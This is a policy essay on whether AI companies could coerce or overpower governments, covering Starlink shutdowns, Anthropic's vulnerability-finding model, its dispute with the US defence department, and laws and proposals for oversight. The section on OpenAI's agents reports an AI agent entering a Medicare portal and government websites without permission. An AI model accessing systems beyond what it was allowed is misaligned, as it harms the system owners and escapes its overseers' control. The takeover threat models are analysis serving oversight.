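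Each shutdown also gives customers a reason to leave. Ukraine is finding workarounds, and its NATO allies want their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). Kuragina thinks Ukraine would need years to build an independent satellite network, and that its most realistic option is to combine several kinds of communication with drones that can fly themselves.

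### Threats against governments at home and abroad

Musk has also threatened the United States. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk said SpaceX would decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts and cargo. He withdrew the threat within hours. According to The Asian Age, NASA's lawyers had considered whether it amounted to notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. The government had about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, so each side could do the other a lot of harm.

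Companies have had more success against governments when they demanded less. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia because parliament was about to pass a law making platforms pay publishers. The block also removed health departments' and emergency services' pages. Within a week the government agreed to amend the law, and Facebook restored the news. Its parent company, Meta, tried the same tactic in Canada in 2023. The Canadian government did not give in, and the block was still in place two years later.

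In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal expects AI companies to acquire similar leverage. In a dispute over tax or regulation, they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, which leaves most countries with few alternatives. Segal also predicts that a company with superintelligence, which does not exist today, could use cyberattacks or exotic new weapons to seize power.

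### A private lead in finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model could also carry out multi-stage cyberattacks by itself.

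Armed forces and intelligence agencies spend heavily on finding such flaws, so this was a private lead in a capability of military value. Anthropic used this lead for defence. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to companies whose software or networks many people rely on, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They could repair flaws before other developers had comparable models.

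Governments got less access to the model than one might expect, given its capabilities. Anthropic discussed it with American officials and let the British institute test it, but none of the partners it named at the launch was a government. A ministry that wanted to check its own systems with the model had to ask a private company for permission. Anthropic could therefore choose whose defences to improve first and withhold that help from others in the meantime.

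The lead was short. Within weeks the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable at these tasks. Anthropic must have had its model for some time before announcing it, so the true lead was probably longer, but it still looks like months. Repairing the world's software takes longer than that. Anthropic expected it to take years, so even the second or third developer to reach this level could find plenty of unfixed flaws.

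If Anthropic had wanted to use the lead against a government, it would have met the first of the six conditions, discovery, and perhaps the second, since few outsiders knew about the model. It would also have needed no factories. But a secret list of flaws is the kind of advantage Green and Long describe, because the target can repair a flaw once it knows about it. A company that disrupted a government's computers might also do considerable damage without getting any closer to governing, because it would still have to deal with soldiers whose equipment is mostly offline, as Steckler points out.

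Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence about what other companies would do, and another company might have told nobody. Anthropic had commercial reasons to behave responsibly, and it was in a public dispute with the US defence department at the time.

### OpenAI's agents in government systems

Some AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have entered government computers without permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents also entered US government websites. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

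The incident suggests that some government systems are easy enough to enter that an AI agent can do it unprompted, and that a government may take about three months to find out. A company preparing an attack could do a lot in that time.

An agent breaking into a health portal without instructions is weak evidence that a company could coerce a government. To do that, a company has to choose a target that matters, cause harm when it wants to, and stop when the government gives in. The break-in suggests that the agent's developer lacks that kind of control. It also doesn't show that the company could shut down a hospital or a power grid, or withstand the government's response.

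We cannot tell from these accidents whether a deliberate attack would do more damage or less. Attackers would look for important systems and try to hide, but the most important systems tend to be better protected.

### AI spending and defence research

AI companies now spend sums that only governments used to spend on technology. Pruet and colleagues compare private investment in AI with the roughly $140 billion the US defence department planned to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. The table adds figures from Segal and the spending plans three large technology companies announced in early 2026.

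| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US defence research, development and testing | 2025 | About $140 billion |
| US government AI research outside defence | 2025 | About $3.3 billion |
| US private investment in AI | 2024 | More than $109 billion |
| Planned capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | 2026 | About $500 billion |

The three companies plan to spend about three and a half times the defence research budget. Most of the money is for data centres and the chips inside them, but some of it is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

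Amazon planned roughly $200 billion in capital spending for 2026. Another Manhattan Project would cost about $14 billion a year in today's money, or 7 per cent of that budget. One per cent would be $2 billion, which is more than the whole of Aum Shinrikyo was worth by one of its leaders' estimates. A company of this size could pay for a secret weapons programme, at least if its accountants and directors did not ask what the money was for.

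However, most of what companies spend on data centres could not be turned into weapons. The defence department's research budget pays for prototypes, test ranges and people who know how to make explosives and engines. That is only part of the department's total budget, which was about $850 billion in 2025 and also covered soldiers, fuel, maintenance and new equipment. The armed forces also still have the ships and aircraft they bought in earlier decades, which a company that started buying weapons today would not have.

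Chips can help to design weapons, so the comparison has some meaning. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would need to redirect its computing power in a national emergency. The same question applies to companies. A company that owns its data centres could presumably switch a large share of their computing power from customers to weapons research within days, although the customers would notice. It could not convert the buildings into a drone factory nearly as quickly.

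The totals also combine companies that compete. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta will not pool their money to overthrow a government, and any one that tried would have to worry that the other two might help the government resist.

### What dependence is worth

The cases of withholding suggest a rough upper limit on what a company can demand. If losing a service would cost a state $500 million a month, and replacing it would take 12 months, the state should refuse any demand that would cost it more than $6 billion. A payment or a change to a media law may well fall below that limit, but permanent obedience would almost certainly exceed it, because its costs would continue long after the state could have found another supplier.

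A company's threats also become less effective with use, because a customer that has been threatened once has good reason to start building a replacement, even if it gives in the first time.

This calculation fails for a country at war, such as Ukraine. It may lose territory or the war itself before it can replace a lost supplier, so the harm is hard to limit. Small states that rely on one foreign supplier are the most exposed, particularly if they cannot afford an alternative. Yet even Ukraine resumed its refinery strikes, although it was resisting the United States as well as a company.

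Withholding a service also does not let a company take control of a state, as an army can. SpaceX could stop a drone from reaching its target, but it could not make Ukrainian officers take orders or put its own people in charge of a ministry. A company has even less power over its own government, which may legally control the service, as Musk says the US government does with Starshield.

Withholding technology and using force are more worrying together than either is alone. A shutdown probably does the most harm before the victim adapts, and a coup can be over by the time it does. If an army came to depend on one company's AI for its communications and weapons, that company could switch them off for a weekend while a much smaller force seized the capital. No company has tried this, and no major army yet depends so completely on a single AI supplier.

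## What governments can do to a company that pulls ahead

People who plot to overthrow the US government by force can go to prison for up to twenty years, so the police could arrest a company's leaders for planning a coup without any special law on AI. But they would need evidence of the plot, because having a large technical lead is not a crime. To act sooner, the government would have to use other laws, most of which Congress wrote for other purposes.

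### Laws for bombs, patents and wartime supplies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a whole technology under state control. It gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of nearly all fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and it banned patents on atomic weapons. Information about how to make these weapons became secret automatically, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. In 1979 the government used this rule to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing a journalist's account of how the hydrogen bomb worked. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material.

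Congress would find it harder to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for AI. The government already owned the bombs and the factories in 1946 because it had paid for them, whereas private investors own the leading AI companies. Congress also took a year after Hiroshima to pass the Act, even though it knew what an atomic bomb could do, and it could not easily ban a weapon that nobody outside one laboratory had imagined.

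Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, and lifted it within months after protests. The Act is almost useless against a secret weapons project because it covers only people who apply for patents, and a laboratory that planned to use its weapon would want to keep the design secret anyway.

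The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. A president could use it to get access to a company's best AI, which would shrink the company's lead over the state. However, Commerce Department rules let a company refuse an order if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item. Those exceptions might protect a company that had never sold its most advanced model to anyone.

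### Seizing a company

The US government has sometimes taken over private businesses. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied a wartime labour order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he needed authority from Congress to do this, and he returned the mills.

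A president who seized an AI company without clear authority might also lose in court, but eight weeks could be long enough to find out what the company was doing. If Congress authorised the seizure, the Constitution would require fair compensation, and investors value the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Soldiers could occupy a data centre quickly, but the government would need the company's engineers, or people like them, to understand and run the models inside.

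China's government faces fewer obstacles. Its 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside most large firms. In November 2020, two days before shares in the financial company Ant Group were due to start trading, regulators halted the public sale. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. He then disappeared from public view for about three months and later gave up control of the company, which no Chinese court was likely to restore to him.

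Those powers make it easier to stop a company, but not necessarily to notice what it is doing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it publicly. A Chinese company's most advanced internal model could therefore fall outside the rules too, although officials have other ways to ask about it.

### Anthropic and the defence department

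In 2026 the US government used some of its powers against Anthropic, a leading AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

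That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop anyone connected with the department from working with it. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated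 it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that relied on them six months to do so. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun dropping Claude.

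The department made its formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. One of his reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use. The day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

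Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had used two laws. The courts disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the second ruling at length.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A 2010 law on military computer systems | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
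| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish criticism of the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own conditions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Frazier also criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind.

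The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeal, takes the opposite view. In its response to the California ruling, Joel Thayer, a fellow there, said a company could not expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

The department has meanwhile stopped using Claude. It had allowed 180 days for the removal, until about the start of September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described work still under way on 11 September. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the department had moved to other models. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the military contractor Palantir, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's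 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir's own products had used Claude, so he had a reason to reassure customers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

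### What each side could do to the other

The government imposed the ban three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and the first final ruling came six months after the ban. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than avoiding interference with the department during a military conflict. A court might be at least as reluctant to protect a company that officials suspected of building weapons.

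But these measures cut Anthropic's sales without stopping its research. Five weeks after the designation, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of software flaws. Ten days later Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. The government was seeking Anthropic's help while treating it as a threat, because few others could offer such a model.

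Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, and its success in replacing Claude suggests he was right. If one company were years ahead of the rest, excluding it would hurt the government more than the company. The government would also lose some of the contact that might help it learn what the company was doing. So exclusion is a weaker threat against the kind of company that might overpower a state.

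Anthropic had less power over the department than SpaceX has over Starlink's users, whose terminals SpaceX can switch off. The copies of Claude that the military used ran on other organisations' computers, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" them. Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude. Its two restrictions were promises in a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing.

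The appeals court thought this missed part of the problem. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old one forever. At today's pace, an army could keep an old model while it looked for a new supplier. During a fast feedback loop, a model might become obsolete within weeks, which would give its developer much more power over any army that relied on it.

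The dispute is weak evidence of what governments could do to a company that wanted to seize power. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, and then went to court. The government never used the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether it could have forced the company to retrain its model. A company with a secret weapon would not need a federal contract and might not care about losing one.

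### What a government could see

Officials cannot use any of these powers until they suspect something. A government can easily find out where an AI company's data centres are, because the company has to buy chips, get planning permission and connect to the grid. The data centres' power use is also hard to miss. A hundred thousand advanced chips and their cooling equipment draw about 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use.

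Governments would find it much harder to learn what the chips are doing. If the largest AI company in Forethought's projection for 2030 secretly gave 1 per cent of its chips to weapons research, it would have the equivalent of 50,000 to 500 million researchers working on it. Its electricity bill would look the same as if those chips were answering customers' questions.

In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues say one of the most important unknowns is whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability". If it can, they expect traditional warning signs to become less useful and entirely new ones to emerge, but they do not say what the new signs would be.

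AI could also help governments find secrets. Pruet and colleagues suggest it may be able to infer protected information from unprotected facts. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told them that enemies could locate American forces from patterns in the forces' operations. Investigators might uncover a company's secrets in a similar way, by comparing its purchases, deliveries and recruitment with what its stated business requires. The Japanese police traced Aum's raw materials without AI, but only after people had died.

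A government could also try to repeat the discovery. Anyone clever enough can discover a secret about the physical world, as the American academics who rediscovered GCHQ's cryptography showed. A state whose AI was as good as the company's could ask it what new weapons were possible, then look for signs that somebody was building them. A state with much weaker AI might not know what to look for.

The government's remaining source of warnings is the company's employees, who understand the work better than any inspector. But a company that had automated its research would have few employees left, so the government would have the fewest informants when the company was most capable.

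### What companies have to disclose

In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report when they trained very large models and what their safety tests found. The rule applied whether or not they planned to release the model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers part of the gap. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new model they release, but not on models that stay inside the company. For internal use, they must send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessments,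 normally every three months.

In the worked example, a company with AI doing its research finished designing a weapon in four months. If the company sent the state a summary every three months, the state might receive only one before the design was complete, and the company would have written it.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what a private weapons programme might involve. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, and systems that escape their developer's control. A new kind of drone that engineers designed with help from an AI under their control would not clearly fit any of these.

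New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines under either law would hardly deter a company planning to take over a country. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount that a company spending at the rate Amazon planned for 2026 would spend in less than three minutes.

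SB 53 may do more good by protecting employees who report serious dangers than by requiring summaries from companies. A company that leaves something out of a summary cannot be sure that everyone who knows about the omission will stay quiet.

### Rules that would shorten or expose a lead

Several people have proposed stronger rules. In *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra suggests making AI companies sell any model they use internally. This would make it harder for a company to keep a lead over everyone else, which is the first of the six conditions for overpowering a government. It would also help governments detect secret work, because they could use the same AI as the company.

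A rule that made Anthropic sell Mythos to everyone would have given criminals the same tool as the companies trying to repair their software. A narrower rule could require companies to offer such models only to governments and vetted organisations. The developer would still have an advantage, since it would own more chips than most of its customers and could run many more copies of the model.

Cotra also considers preventing a large lead by keeping several companies at the same level. She notes that a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. Making companies sell their internal models could also narrow the lead, because rivals could use the leader's AI to speed up their own research.

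Her second proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. If this worked, a secret build-out would be much harder, because the company's AI workers would refuse to help with a coup, as human workers can.

In the Anthropic dispute, the department asked only for lawful uses, and Amodei objected that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. An AI system that obeyed the law perfectly would have had no reason to share his concern. It might also have to decide whose interpretation to follow when a president and a court disagreed.

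Both of Cotra's proposals need an outside body to check that companies comply. Checking what a company sells is fairly easy, but an inspector may not find a loyalty that the company has carefully hidden in its AI. Forethought recommends sharing access to the most capable AI among several institutions, including different branches of government, so that no small group controls it alone. A legislature could then use AI to scrutinise the executive, and the executive could use it to scrutinise the company. This would fail if every institution used the same model and its developer had tampered with it, so they would need models from different companies.

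Amodei proposed more detailed rules in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The evaluators would make it harder to hide a project, because a company could replace its own staff with AI but could not replace the evaluators.

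The wait would slow the AI research feedback loop. With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model, three years' worth of progress took about seven months. If "much stronger" meant a year's worth of progress at the old pace, the company would have to wait twice along the way, for four to six months in total, which would extend the seven months to between eleven and thirteen. The delay would be shorter if the company kept making progress with its older models. Even so, a few extra months would matter to investigators as slow as the Japanese police, who needed eight months.

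Amodei runs one of the companies these rules would bind, and he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Large companies could afford the testing more easily than small ones. American rules would also not slow a Chinese developer, so they might replace one company's lead with another's. A company already hiding a model from the government would have no reason to wait before using it.

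### Moving the power to the president

Nationalisation would be the most direct response to a private takeover. The British government took full control of the East India Company 85 years after its first major intervention, but a modern government might have only months. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch worried that the executive branch might then choose which models to release and what they should be loyal to, which would also concentrate power.

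Without strong powers over AI companies, a government might fail to stop a dangerous one, but it could use very strong powers against anybody. This objection is serious because the most detailed forecast of extreme power concentration attributes more of the risk to routes involving a head of government than to company leaders acting alone.

The judge in the California case concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and called the government's evidence of a security risk slim. The same officials would probably decide whether to block a training run under Amodei's plan, or to seize a company under a new law. They might identify a real danger or invent one, and outsiders without access to the models would struggle to tell which.

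Congress tried to solve a version of this problem in 1946. Many people expected the Army to keep the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act gave it to five civilian commissioners and set up a special congressional committee to watch them. The military had the aircraft to deliver the bombs but could get them from the commission only on the president's order. But during the 1950s successive presidents transferred weapons to the armed forces, which wanted them ready for immediate use, and by the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile.
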